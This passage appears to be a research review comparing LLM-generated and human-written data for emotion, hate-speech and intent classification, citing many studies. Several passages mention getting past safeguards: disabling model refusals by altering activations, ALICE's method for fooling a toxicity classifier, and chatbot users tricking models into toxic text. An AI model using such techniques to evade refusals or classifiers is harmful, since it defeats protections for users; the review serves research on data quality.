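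Some pairs of emotions were indistinguishable in the human data. A second type of classifier, which used individual people's ratings to choose between two emotions, correctly distinguished anger from frustration 51% of the time. For anger and disgust, the pair in the invented example, it was right 60% of the time on people's ratings and between 81% and 97% of the time on the models' ratings.

People and models separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones to a similar degree, but they differed on responsibility. The models placed emotions directed at others, such as anger and contempt, far from guilt and shame, whereas responsibility barely separated emotions in people's ratings. After pleasantness, effort accounted for the most variation in people's ratings. Effort is close to arousal, so these ratings roughly resembled the circumplex. For the models, the second dimension was mainly responsibility.

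The models also resembled one another. The researchers ranked the 17 dimensions for each emotion and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.895 among the eight models and 0.617 among eight random groups of people. The difference was especially large for disgust, at 0.846 for the models and 0.378 for the groups of people. If models' writing follows their judgements, this is another reason mixing texts from several models may add little variety.

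### Whether noisy ratings explain the gap

The human raters agreed only modestly, and different people rated different situations, so some of the variation among the guilt situations, for example, comes from who rated each one. This widens the spread of human ratings within each emotion and lowers the separation ratio. The study shows that individual differences are consistent, but that doesn't answer the objection, because genuine differences between raters have the same effect.

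The appendices contain two better tests. In one, the researchers estimated what the human ratings would look like without the noise. They recalculated the spread using one to five raters per situation. Averaging *k* independent errors divides their variance by *k*, so they fitted the equation

*W*_within² = *A* + *B*/*k*

and took *A* as the squared spread that an unlimited number of raters would produce. In the other test, they added noise to the models' ratings to match the uncertainty in the human averages.

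| | Distance between emotions | Spread within emotions | Separation ratio | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, as measured | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| People, estimated without noise | 4.63 | 3.34 | 1.39 | – |
| Models, as measured | 5.31–5.44 | 2.15–2.80 | 1.90–2.53 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Models, with human noise added | 5.17–5.31 | 2.96–3.43 | 1.51–1.80 | 0.52–0.69 |

The average ratio for the models was 2.24. The gap remains in both tests, but they give different estimates of how much of it is noise. Removing noise from the human ratings closes about 10% of the gap, while adding noise to the models closes about 60%.

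The second estimate is probably better. The fitted equation implies that only about 16% of the squared human spread comes from differences between raters. But the averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.441, so these differences account for more than half of the variance in those ratings, and nearly all of that would count as spread within emotions. The rescaling may explain this discrepancy, since holding the total variance fixed hides some of the extra noise from having fewer raters.

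Even with noise added, every model placed emotions significantly further apart than people did, and 73% of the average gap in classifier scores remained. The narrower spread also remained significant for every model except QwQ 32B, for which it was significant in only three of five tries. The models' ratings seem more categorical than those of the 41 participants, though the difference is smaller than the main figures suggest. The participants all lived in one country, so human ratings might vary more in a broader sample.

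### Labels, personas and training stages

Naming the emotion in the question might have encouraged stereotyped answers, so the researchers questioned the models again without the label. The models' ratings became somewhat less categorical but were still significantly more categorical than people's, even though the people had seen the label.

Without the label, the models often described a different emotion from the intended one. When another model read their free-text answers and chose the emotion that fitted best, it chose the intended one only 53% of the time. It never chose contempt, and it chose anger for no more than 36% of any model's answers to the anger situations. When it chose an unintended emotion, it most often chose frustration. When the researchers kept only the situations for which each model had described the intended emotion, the ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24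 to 1.33 for people on the same situations.

These results suggest that the situations were more ambiguous, at least for models, than the students' checks implied, and that the label removes much of the ambiguity. A label could have the same effect when a model generates text to match it. For example, a model prompted to write about anger could be less likely to describe something that might equally be frustration.

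A common way to get more variety is to give the model a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. The researchers tried personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan, but the ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those given without a persona. Personality descriptions had more effect. They widened the spread within emotions and lowered the separation ratio for every model, but they also moved the ratings further from people's in 81% of the combinations of model and personality. Disagreeable personas had the worst effect.

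The study's tests of six successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also give some evidence of when in training the narrowing happens. The spread within emotions was already below the human level after pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. The distance between emotions also began below the human level, and changed most during midtraining, a later stage that used a lot of reasoning data. Fine-tuning and preference training made little further difference to either measure.

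This result fits the earlier evidence that preference training explains only part of the narrowing, but it comes from a single small model. The pretraining result is also hard to interpret. The researchers found little spread within emotions and little distance between them, but a model would show the same pattern if it didn't understand many of the questions and gave nearly the same answer to them all.

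### Mapping how easily texts are learned

Lago and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they compared texts rather than judgements. Their main tool was the data map, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020 to find easy and difficult examples in human datasets. It summarises the probabilities, *p*, that a classifier gives to a text's correct label at different points in training. Confidence is their average, and variability is their standard deviation:

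γ = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜ  σ = √[(1/*T*) Σ (*p*ₜ − γ)²]

Here *T* is the number of points at which the researchers record the probability. A third measure, correctness, is how often the classifier's answer is right during training. The table shows three invented posts, all labelled angry.

| Post | Probability of "angry" at four points | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm furious with you" | 0.80, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.07 | Easy |
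| "Well, that's just great" | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| "Do let me know if I'm boring you" | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard |

The classifier learns the first post immediately, keeps changing its label for the second, and never learns the third. In a dataset of openly furious posts, almost all would be in the top row.

Gemma 27B's emotion data lacked hard examples, but the same model, with the same style of prompt, produced maps resembling the human ones for film-review sentiment and part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on). The lack was therefore not a general feature of the model's writing.

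This result may partly reflect how it was measured. Because posts in the emotion dataset can have several labels, Lago and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all of a post's correct labels. If the probability of joy rises while that of optimism falls, the average barely changes, and the post looks more stable than it is. The average also ignores incorrect labels, so a classifier that gave high probabilities to every emotion would appear very confident. Most of the generated emotion datasets were also easier than the human one when measured by correctness, which does take incorrect labels into account.

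Two datasets can have similar maps even when their texts differ, because each map comes from a classifier trained on one dataset and shows only how difficult that dataset's examples are relative to its own labels. Gemma 27B's film reviews had a map much like that of the human reviews, but a classifier trained on the Gemma reviews scored only 41.6% on human reviews, well below one trained on human text.

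### Scores on human text

The table extends the earlier scores to every task, model and prompt that Lago and colleagues tried in English. For emotion, the score is the number of labels that are both predicted and correct, divided by the number that are predicted, correct or both. For dependency parsing, the task of identifying the grammatical links between words in a sentence, it is the share of links that the classifier gets right. The other tasks are scored by accuracy.

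| Task | Trained on human data | Trained on generated data | Best generated score as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 59.0 | 26.4–43.5 | 74% |
| Sentiment | 58.1 | 19.2–44.1 | 76% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.0 | 69.5–83.9 | 90% |
| Dependency parsing | 93.2 | 8.5–36.2 | 39% |

People largely agree about which words are nouns and verbs, so part-of-speech tagging is a useful comparison for a subjective category like emotion. Generated data came much closer to human data on tagging than on emotion. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found a similar divide. In every task except sentiment, classifiers trained on generated data matched or beat open language models that classified the texts directly.

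Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. Parsing is about as objective as tagging, but generated data did far worse on it because the models often failed to produce valid grammatical structures. Lago and colleagues had to repair about 28% of the links. Generated data can fail because the model makes labelling mistakes or because it misses part of a category, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two.

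Lago and colleagues also trained classifiers on only a third of each dataset, chosen by how easy or hard the examples were. For the emotion data generated by Qwen, the third with the highest correctness gave a score of 49.0, compared with 40.8 for the full dataset. Scores also rose by about two points each for the Llama and Gemma 12B data, but fell for the Olmo data. Discarding the difficult generated examples therefore usually helped, as one would expect if many of them had wrong or doubtful labels.

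Difficult human examples were much more useful. The third of the human posts with the lowest correctness gave a score of 46.5, higher than any of the full generated datasets. So adding hard examples isn't enough to repair a generated dataset. Hard examples seem to help when they are difficult in the way human posts are, with a defensible label but unusual expression.

All the text came from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Within the Gemma family, the emotion score with the simplest prompt rose with model size, from 33.7 at 4 billion parameters to 35.3 at 12 billion and 41.4 at 27 billion. Including two human examples in the prompt added another two to four points. A much larger model might therefore close more of the gap. But the three models with the most categorical judgements in CoRE, before the researchers added noise,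 were among its newest, so better models may not produce more human-like categories.

### Emotional texts from invented people

*Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* describes PersonaGen, a system that tries to make generated emotional text more varied by inventing a different author for each text. It first draws an age, gender, occupation and personality type from distributions meant to resemble the real population. It then adds a background, including education, religion, family and income, and finally a setting, such as chatting with a doctor online in a hospital lobby. GPT-4.1-mini then writes one or two short sentences that express a given emotion in that person's voice.

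A classifier trained on some of these texts and tested on others reached an F1 of 0.80 over seven emotions. Fear scored 0.92 and anger 0.91, while joy and pleasure scored just over 0.60. The researchers also generated 3,000 tweets covering six emotions and trained a classifier on them. When tested on real tweets, it was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a classifier trained on real tweets. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.80 because the two experiments used different texts and emotions, but the two classifiers tested on real tweets can be compared fairly with each other.

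The personas seem to have contributed little. A simpler method that shuffled attributes in the prompt reached 34.8%, about one point less. This may be because personas change the circumstances of an emotion more than the emotion itself. A nurse and a retired fisherman may be angry about different things and use different words, but still express the same plain anger. The CoRE results with national personas are consistent with this, although they concern ratings.

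Other features of PersonaGen also make unusual texts less likely. Its instructions require every text to reflect the emotion clearly, which discourages the sulking and irony that make human anger hard to recognise. In a broader comparison, Das and colleagues found that generated text often lacked humour and sarcasm. PersonaGen also uses a model to reject implausible people and settings. This is useful for excluding combinations such as a lawyer in elementary school, but it may also exclude people whose lives are unusual but realistic.

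GPT-4o, rather than people, judged how human the texts seemed. It gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for grammar, which is a questionable merit in a substitute for tweets, since real tweets often contain grammatical errors.

### How the texts strike human readers

In the most useful test, people would rate how typical and how intense each text is in a mix of human and generated texts with the same emotion label, without knowing the source of each. The ratings would show whether generated anger, for example, is stronger, milder or just more uniform than human anger. Several studies do part of this.

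In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated generated texts for six basic emotions on scales from 0 to 7. Such a scale could distinguish irritation from rage, which a single label does not. Human posts rated the same way would provide the missing baseline.

*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) compares emotional intensity in human and generated text. Gemma, Llama and Claude models replied to social media posts or continued them, and most of what they wrote was less intense than the original, especially in anger, fear, disgust and joy. The models were not asked for any emotion, so this finding does not contradict the idea that models asked for anger produce its plainest and strongest form, since a model that writes mildly in conversation can still write a furious message on request.

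The intensity scores also came from a classifier, which scored each emotion between 0 and 1. These scores may measure how recognisable an emotion is as much as how strong it is. A quietly vicious remark could score lower than a mild complaint containing the word "angry".

Human readers can rate generated text highly even when it is repetitive. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people gave model-written replies average empathy ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for human replies. Each reply may be a good example of empathy even though the collection follows a template. Rating texts one at a time would not reveal this, so researchers need to compare how the ratings are distributed and how much the texts differ from one another.

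*Reading with Intent* (2025) used human readers to check a generated emotion dataset indirectly. The researchers trained a model on the dataset and had it rewrite human posts to express a different emotion. Annotators then judged 1,350 samples, 150 for each of nine emotions and figures of speech. The researchers argue that if the model can do this reliably without changing the facts, its training data must represent human emotion meaningfully. However, a convincing rewrite needs only one recognisable form of the target emotion, so a model could pass this test even if every angry person in its training data said they were angry.

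## Toxic and hateful language in generated data

Toxicity usually means any rude, abusive or threatening language. Hate speech is narrower and attacks people for their race, religion, gender or another part of their identity. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) points out that definitions vary and that people who share a definition still disagree about particular texts. For *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled each of 400 generated texts as hateful or not. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.411, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

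A generated dataset therefore has no settled human category to match, but it can still leave out kinds of text that a hate speech classifier must handle. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from classifiers' scores rather than from comparing the texts.

### Texts that are hard to place

Open threats are easy to recognise, as are slurs meant as insults. Other texts fall just inside or just outside the boundary of hate speech.

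Implicit hate attacks a group without swearwords or slurs, for example through irony or a stereotype. It can be much more common than explicit hate. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses Latent Hatred, a human-sourced collection of 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About 33% of the tweets are labelled as implicit hate and only 5% as explicit hate.

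*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) explains that a reclaimed slur can be abusive or can affirm membership of a group, depending on who uses it and where. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on examples of queer slang. One was trained on human-written comments and the other on generated statements, and both rated the examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) attributes such mistakes partly to training data that come mainly from outside the group.

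Someone who quotes an insult to report it, or who speaks out against prejudice, also uses words that are common in hate speech. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) gives "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as a harmless statement that detectors flag. Whether other remarks are hateful depends on the speaker. In one post that Casula and Tonelli list as not hateful, a woman who wears a hijab jokes that people on the bus would rather stand than sit next to her. Another passenger could make a similar remark as an attack.

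Reclaimed slurs, quotations and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) are usually harmless but differ from typical harmless text, so a dataset needs unusual examples of both hateful and harmless text. A model asked for hateful posts and then for harmless ones will probably write few such examples.

### A small stock of insults

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, compared human and generated toxic text in a study of detoxification, which means rewriting a toxic sentence in neutral language without changing its meaning. Such systems learn from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Pletenev and colleagues took the neutral sentences from a human dataset, ParaDetox, and had five models write toxic versions. They then trained the same network on each set of pairs and tested it on human-written toxic sentences.

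The network trained on human data scored 0.481 on a measure that combines neutral style, preserved meaning and fluency. Networks trained on the generated pairs scored between 0.428 and 0.459. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, compared with 293 to 367 in the generated sets. Some models relied heavily on one word.

| Uses of toxic terms | Human data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
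| Most common term | 6,080 | 8,223 | 15,413 |
| Five most common terms together | 14,458 | 19,954 | 27,758 |
| Most common term's share of the five | 42% | 41% | 56% |

Qwen3 used one expletive 15,413 times. Llama used the five terms about as evenly as people did, but more often. If the datasets were of similar size, both models wrote more openly abusive text than people did.

Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the narrow vocabulary caused the lower scores, but their figures support this only weakly. The generated set that gave the best score had 310 distinct insults, while a set with 342 gave one of the worst. Pletenev and colleagues also had the models add toxicity to negative film reviews. Those sets contained up to 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, yet the resulting networks scored only 0.322 to 0.362, largely because they preserved meaning less well. Something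 other than the number of distinct insults evidently matters, such as how naturally an insult fits the sentence.

### Refusals and requests for profanity

The safety training that teaches most chat models to refuse requests for hateful text can't be the direct cause of the narrow vocabulary here, because Pletenev and colleagues had disabled the models' refusals by altering their activations. They had also chosen a sampling method meant to increase variety. However, their prompt asked for toxic language with profanity "if possible", so the vocabulary partly reflects the instructions.

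Safety training has a clearer effect on which models write the hateful examples. *PersonaHate* sent the same prompts to eight models. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable answers to 12.3% of them and Llama 3.1 8B to 99.2%. Automated judges labelled about 4% of the commercial models' usable texts as hateful, compared with 15% to 19% of the open models' texts. As a result, the five small open models wrote about 95% of the hateful texts, while the three commercial models wrote about 5% of them despite writing a fifth of all the texts.

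Safety training by itself seems to make text milder, but it can indirectly push a dataset towards explicit abuse, because researchers trying to get past refusals may switch to more compliant models or word their requests more bluntly. Filtering can add to this effect if the filter recognises open insults more reliably than insinuations. If the model also has only a few ways of making a sentence toxic, much of the remaining text will be stock profanity. This account fits the evidence, but no study has measured each step's contribution separately.

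*PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) tried to generate abusive messages for the game World of Tanks, but found them generic compared with the short, slang-heavy messages that players write. *ToxiGAN* (2026), in which a language model guides a separate text generator, produced texts that scored at least as high for toxicity as the original data. Training on these texts still improved classifiers, so more toxic text isn't necessarily bad training data.

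*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) is a small counter-example. The researchers had models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and kept the 184 rewrites that a moderation tool still judged harmful. Tests showed no significant differences between these and the original posts. But the models could reuse the target and argument of a post written by a person, which a model starting from a label has to invent.

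### An early attempt at implicit hate

ToxiGen shows that generated hate need not contain much profanity. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half intended to be toxic and half harmless. They gave the model lists of example sentences to continue. The toxic lists began with implicit hate that people had posted on hate forums and Reddit, and the researchers then added the best of the model's own answers. In the final dataset, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

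That is a loose test of implicitness, since a plain statement of hatred for a group would pass it. To get more difficult examples, the researchers also developed a method called ALICE, which makes a language model and a toxicity classifier compete over each word. It scores a possible next word *w* by

λ_L log *p*_LM(*w*) + λ_C log *p*_CLF(text including *w*)

where *p*_LM is the language model's probability for the word and *p*_CLF is the classifier's probability for the label that the researchers want it to give by mistake. After a toxic prompt, for instance, the method favours words that sound natural and also make the classifier more confident that the text is harmless. Both weights were 0.5.

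ALICE does the opposite of the filtering described earlier, where a judge removes doubtful examples, and it produced more ambiguous text. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive), people rated ALICE's answers to toxic prompts 2.97 on average, compared with 3.75 for ordinary sampling. The classifier HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of ALICE's texts, compared with 16.8% for ordinary sampling.

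ALICE made the toxic labels less accurate. When the prompt was toxic, people judged the generated text to be toxic only 40.3% of the time with ALICE, compared with 67.7% with ordinary sampling. The researchers used the intended labels for training, so many harmless statements were labelled toxic in the training data. ALICE generated only about 5% of the dataset, so most of these errors came from ordinary sampling.

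Training HateBERT on ToxiGen still improved its performance on human-written text. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred, and from 0.60 to 0.71 and from 0.47 to 0.66 on two other human-written datasets. On ToxiGen's test statements, which GPT-3 generated, it rose from 0.57 to 0.96. The classifier had learned much more about GPT-3's version of implicit hate than about implicit hate in general.

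### Hateful monologues from invented speakers

*PersonaHate* makes a much stronger case for generated data. Its researchers collected long, hostile posts from 4chan's politics board and had GPT-4o infer what sort of person had written each one. After removing near-duplicates, they added 200,000 general-purpose personas, for a pool of about 457,000. They then chose 2,285 by repeatedly picking the persona least like those already chosen.

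The researchers used each persona in prompts about 34 identity groups. The prompt described a novelist working on a character study and asked for a short monologue giving the character's private positive or negative views of the group. Eight models produced 791,283 usable texts. Six automated judges classified each text, and it counted as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful. The researchers then drew a training set of 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group.

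Personas made the text more varied, and the effect was larger than in PersonaGen's emotional texts. With GPT-4o-mini, the average distance between embeddings was 0.58 with personas and 0.42 without. The effect may be larger because many of the personas describe attitudes, which change the hatred itself as well as the speaker's circumstances. Both sets of text were generated, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is as varied as human hate speech. A character who reveals private views in a monologue also has little reason to hint, quote or reply to anyone.

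DeBERTa-v3, a small network with no earlier training on hate speech, averaged an F1 of 77.5 over four test sets after training on these texts. Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, averaged 78.6 when simply asked to classify the same test sets. Variety mattered as well as quantity, since using eight generators instead of one raised the average F1 by 3.9 points with the number of training texts fixed at 10,000.

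The method can also respond quickly to new kinds of hate, for which few teams could collect and label human examples as easily. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 540 generated texts about recent topics, such as hostility over masks and vaccines, raised its F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 on a test of six such topics. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the commercial systems tested, scored 69.8.

Generated data are attractive for similar reasons in languages with little labelled text. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on synthetic data in Hindi and Vietnamese matched or beat models trained on the scarce human data. But the method it highlights translated human-written English posts and replaced the targets of the hate with local ones, so most of the hateful content came from people.

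The *PersonaHate* averages cover four test sets, one of which is itself generated, so the table separates it from the three human-written ones. The first three detectors had already been trained on other hate speech or toxicity data, while Llama is a general-purpose model.

| F1 before and after training on PersonaHate | Average of three human test sets | Generated test set |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 69.6 → 71.6 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
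| LFTW-RoBERTa | 73.8 → 73.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 → 76.3 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 85.8 |

The existing detectors improved a great deal on generated text but little or not at all on human text. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had already been trained on 13 human datasets, got slightly worse on human text. Llama improved by more than seven points on both kinds of text, though some of that gain may come from learning the task. The new data seem most useful for a model trained on little human hate speech.

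The tests also left out many borderline posts. Where a dataset had a separate label for "offensive" text, the researchers removed those posts and kept only the hateful and harmless ones. This reduced the Davidson test set from 24,783 posts to 5,593. In the training data, texts that split the judges evenly counted as harmless under the four-vote rule.

Human labels show how uncertain that middle is. In the sample of 400 texts, the automated judges agreed with the annotators on 276 of the 281 texts that all three annotators labelled the same way. On the other 119, where the annotators disagreed, the judges matched the majority only about 61% of the time.

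Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't offer PersonaHate as a replacement for human-authored benchmarks, which capture natural conversation, social context and the norms of particular platforms. They also say that implicit hate, counterspeech, reclaimed slurs, quotation and context-dependent remarks remain difficult to label.

### Realistic texts and useful texts

A text is realistic if a reader would believe that a person wrote it, and useful for training if it helps a classifier judge other texts correctly. The study by Casula and Tonelli did not find that more realistic texts were more useful for training.

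They began with 1,000 human-written social media posts and used four small models to generate up to 30,000 more. They kept a new text only if a classifier trained on the original posts gave it the intended label. They repeated this for 16 combinations of model and method, then trained a classifier on both the original and generated posts. Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged 70 generated texts from each combination. The table shows a selection, all from prompts that didn't specify a target group.

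| Added to the 1,000 human posts | Judged realistic | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.773 |
| T5, with examples in the prompt | 0% | 0.798 |
| OPT-IML, fine-tuned | 0% | 0.796 |
| OPT, fine-tuned | 0% | 0.774 |
| Flan-T5, with examples in the prompt | 86% | 0.774 |

Among the classifiers whose only added data was generated text, the best and one of the two worst used texts that the annotators never judged realistic. The other of the two worst used the most realistic texts, but only about 300 of its hateful examples had passed the filter, so quantity may also have affected its score. The differences between the classifiers are also small. Without any added text, the score varied by about 0.02 between runs, nearly as much as the largest gain.

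Nonsense may help because it puts familiar words into new combinations. Results from a simpler method support this. Replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words in the original posts gave a score of 0.799, while repeating the posts unchanged left it at 0.773. Combining such edits with text from T5 gave the best overall score, 0.805. But on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose classifiers' weaknesses, that combination did worse than word edits alone for all seven target groups.

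The annotators also found that when the prompt named a target, such as religion or disability, only 36% to 66% of the texts were about it, although 74% to 96% of the labels they could judge were correct. When prompted for a hateful post about age, one model produced one attacking white men instead. A team that requests equal numbers of texts about each target might therefore still end up with an unbalanced dataset.

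These models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and current ones write far more convincingly. People took 59% of the PersonaHate sample for human writing and rated its naturalness at 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for real posts. Realistic text is still not always useful, because it may be just another typical example. Most annotators took 90.5% of the sampled ToxiGen statements for human writing, yet HateBERT learned to recognise such statements much better than it recognised hate written by people. Nonsensical text that improves a classifier would also be useless for studying how people express hatred.

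### Human text from the wrong setting

Human-sourced data can also misrepresent toxicity if they come from a different setting than the one being measured. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had typed into Vicuna, an open chatbot, and about 7% were toxic. People on social media tend to state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions or give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly. Some users also try to trick the chatbot into writing toxic text, with requests that may contain nothing offensive.

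Lin and colleagues trained the same network on several datasets and tested it on these messages. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic messages that the network flagged.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (human-written online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen (generated statements) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
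| ConvAbuse (conversations with chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

Human-written comments were no better than GPT-3's statements as training data, but they led to different mistakes. The network trained on Jigsaw's human-written comments missed four in five toxic messages. The one trained on ToxiGen's GPT-3 statements found most of them, but about four in five of the messages it flagged were harmless. Combining six older datasets gave an F1 of 42.7, lower than ConvAbuse alone, so having more data didn't make up for taking it from the wrong setting.

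A classifier trained on generated text may score poorly on human text only because the two datasets cover different kinds of toxicity, even if each represents its own kind well. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) generated Portuguese hate speech aimed at minorities and trained a classifier on it. The classifier failed on general social media posts, and classifiers trained on such posts failed to detect hate against minorities. But the classifier trained on generated text did work on another dataset about minorities.

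## User intent in generated data

Intent is what a person wants when they send a message. A student who types "Timetable?" to a university chatbot wants to know when classes take place. Intent differs from topic. "What is a natural key?" and "How does a natural key differ from a business key?" concern the same part of a database course, but the first calls for a definition and the second for a comparison. Intent also differs from wording, because people can request a definition in many ways, including by typing only the term.

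Harmful intent is harder to label, because the same words can serve a harmless or a malicious purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs each of its queries with one harmless motive and one malicious one. One query is about how to make fire without matches, which a camper and an arsonist might both want to know, so the intent can't be determined from the text alone.

A dataset of requests can misrepresent how people express each intent, and it can also misrepresent how common each intent is.

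### Broad questions and popular pages

Generated requests are not always narrower than real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared two sets of questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's NotebookLM wrote one set from the faculty's web pages and documents. The other set came from 89 students, who listed questions they had recently needed answered. The bottom two rows of the table show how often the five returned pages included the one with the answer.

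| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Answered by the three most-needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No fixed page to match | 0% | 49% |
| Best of three search systems | 0.896 | 0.545 |
| Always returning the five most-needed pages | 0.233 | 0.545 |

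On the students' questions, a trivial strategy that ignores the question did at least as well as the best search system. The same strategy failed on more than three-quarters of the generated questions, because the generator had spread them across the whole site. A generated test set therefore overstates the importance of searching well and understates the importance of getting a few popular pages right.

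Generated questions can also favour the wrong system. Adding keyword matching to one search system raised its score on generated questions from 0.849 to 0.896, because those questions are long and contain many keywords. On the students' questions, the score fell from 0.545 to 0.527, a difference of three questions out of 165, and each search took 1.7 times as long.

The generated questions drew on 165 pages and the students' questions on 53. Some of that difference may be due to sample size, since only 165 of the students' questions had an answer on a fixed page, and smaller samples of the generated questions also covered fewer pages. But sample size doesn't explain the different mix of topics, because random samples of 165 generated questions had nearly the same mix as the full generated set.

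The generated questions were broader, but they also missed much of what students wanted. About 7.5% of students' questions fell into the academic calendar category, which had no generated questions. Nearly half of the students' questions needed live or personal information or were too vague to match to a page. A generator that starts from a page will rarely write such questions, because the page contains the answer.

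The students answered a survey, and people may write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot. The generator ran with its default settings, so a prompt that asked for short questions about everyday needs might have produced text closer to what the students wrote.

### Requests with too much detail

An early study of voice assistants found that writing from a document also makes requests more specific. In *Synthetic Query Generation using Large Language Models for Virtual Assistants*, Sannigrahi, Fraga-Silva and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models the introductions to the Wikipedia articles on about 14,000 musicians and asked for 40 spoken requests about each musician. GPT-4's requests averaged 8.3 words, compared with 3.8 for requests made by inserting names into templates, such as "play Post Malone". The models often named particular songs or albums, although the prompt didn't tell them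 to.

To see how closely the requests resembled real ones, Sannigrahi and colleagues built a simple statistical model of two years of real queries. It predicts each word from the three before it, and a request *q* receives the score

NLL(*q*) = −Σ log *P*(*q*ᵢ | *q*₁ … *q*ᵢ₋₁)

where a lower score means a more probable request. The templates scored much better than the language models' requests, which Sannigrahi and colleagues took to represent rare uses of the assistant. However, the score is a sum over words, so longer requests nearly always look less probable. Any particular eight-word request is rare, even if many people make eight-word requests. The templates also had an advantage because experts had based them on the most frequent real queries.

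Almost no requests appeared in both the template set and the set from one of the GPT-3.5 models. In this case, a language model could add the unusual requests that a dataset lacks, provided that another source supplies the common ones.

### Asking for an explanation without saying so

In *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026) show what happens when a classifier has learned only the typical way to express an intent. They built a French-language chatbot that sorts students' questions about database design into five intents: defining, explaining, illustrating or comparing concepts, and identifying a concept from a description.

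They tested it on 96 designed questions and on 195 questions that 24 students asked over three weeks. They call the designed set synthetic, but the course instructor wrote it, not a language model. The set is still relevant because the instructor wrote the questions to fit chosen intents, as a model does when it starts from a label.

The detector scores each intent by looking for listed words and patterns. An action verb such as "explain" adds 3 points, a logical connector 2, a discourse marker 4 and a sentence pattern 5. The detector assigns an intent only if exactly one scores at least 3 points. "Explain natural keys" would reach 3 points on its verb alone, while "I'm lost with natural keys" might contain no listed word or pattern.

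The table gives F1 scores for this detector and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that did the same task. The table leaves out "identify", which had only four real examples.

| | Detector, designed | Detector, real | Gemini, designed | Gemini, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define | 80.0 | 77.3 | 94.6 | 85.4 |
| Explain | 44.0 | 17.0 | 57.6 | 87.0 |
| Compare | 71.7 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
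| Illustrate | 66.7 | 88.9 | 35.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | 65.6 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 80.6 |

The detector found only about 8 of the students' 86 real requests for an explanation (9% recall), though it never mistook another kind of question for one (perfect precision). Brisson and colleagues report that it recognised only prototypical phrasings, with an imperative verb and an explicit signal.

Gemini did far better on the real requests than on the designed ones, so the real requests were not harder in themselves. Many of the designed questions combined several intents, which may have made them difficult for both systems. The detector had trouble with the real requests because students seldom used the words on its list.

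Its average score fell only slightly, from 65.6 to 62.5, because the average gives every intent equal weight and the score for "illustrate" rose, based on only four real questions. But requests for an explanation made up 44% of the real intents, compared with 25% of the designed ones. "Compare" and "identify" together made up 8% of the real intents, compared with 45% of the designed ones. Social messages, off-topic messages and follow-ups to earlier answers, which had no valid intent, made up 19% of the students' messages and were absent from the designed set.

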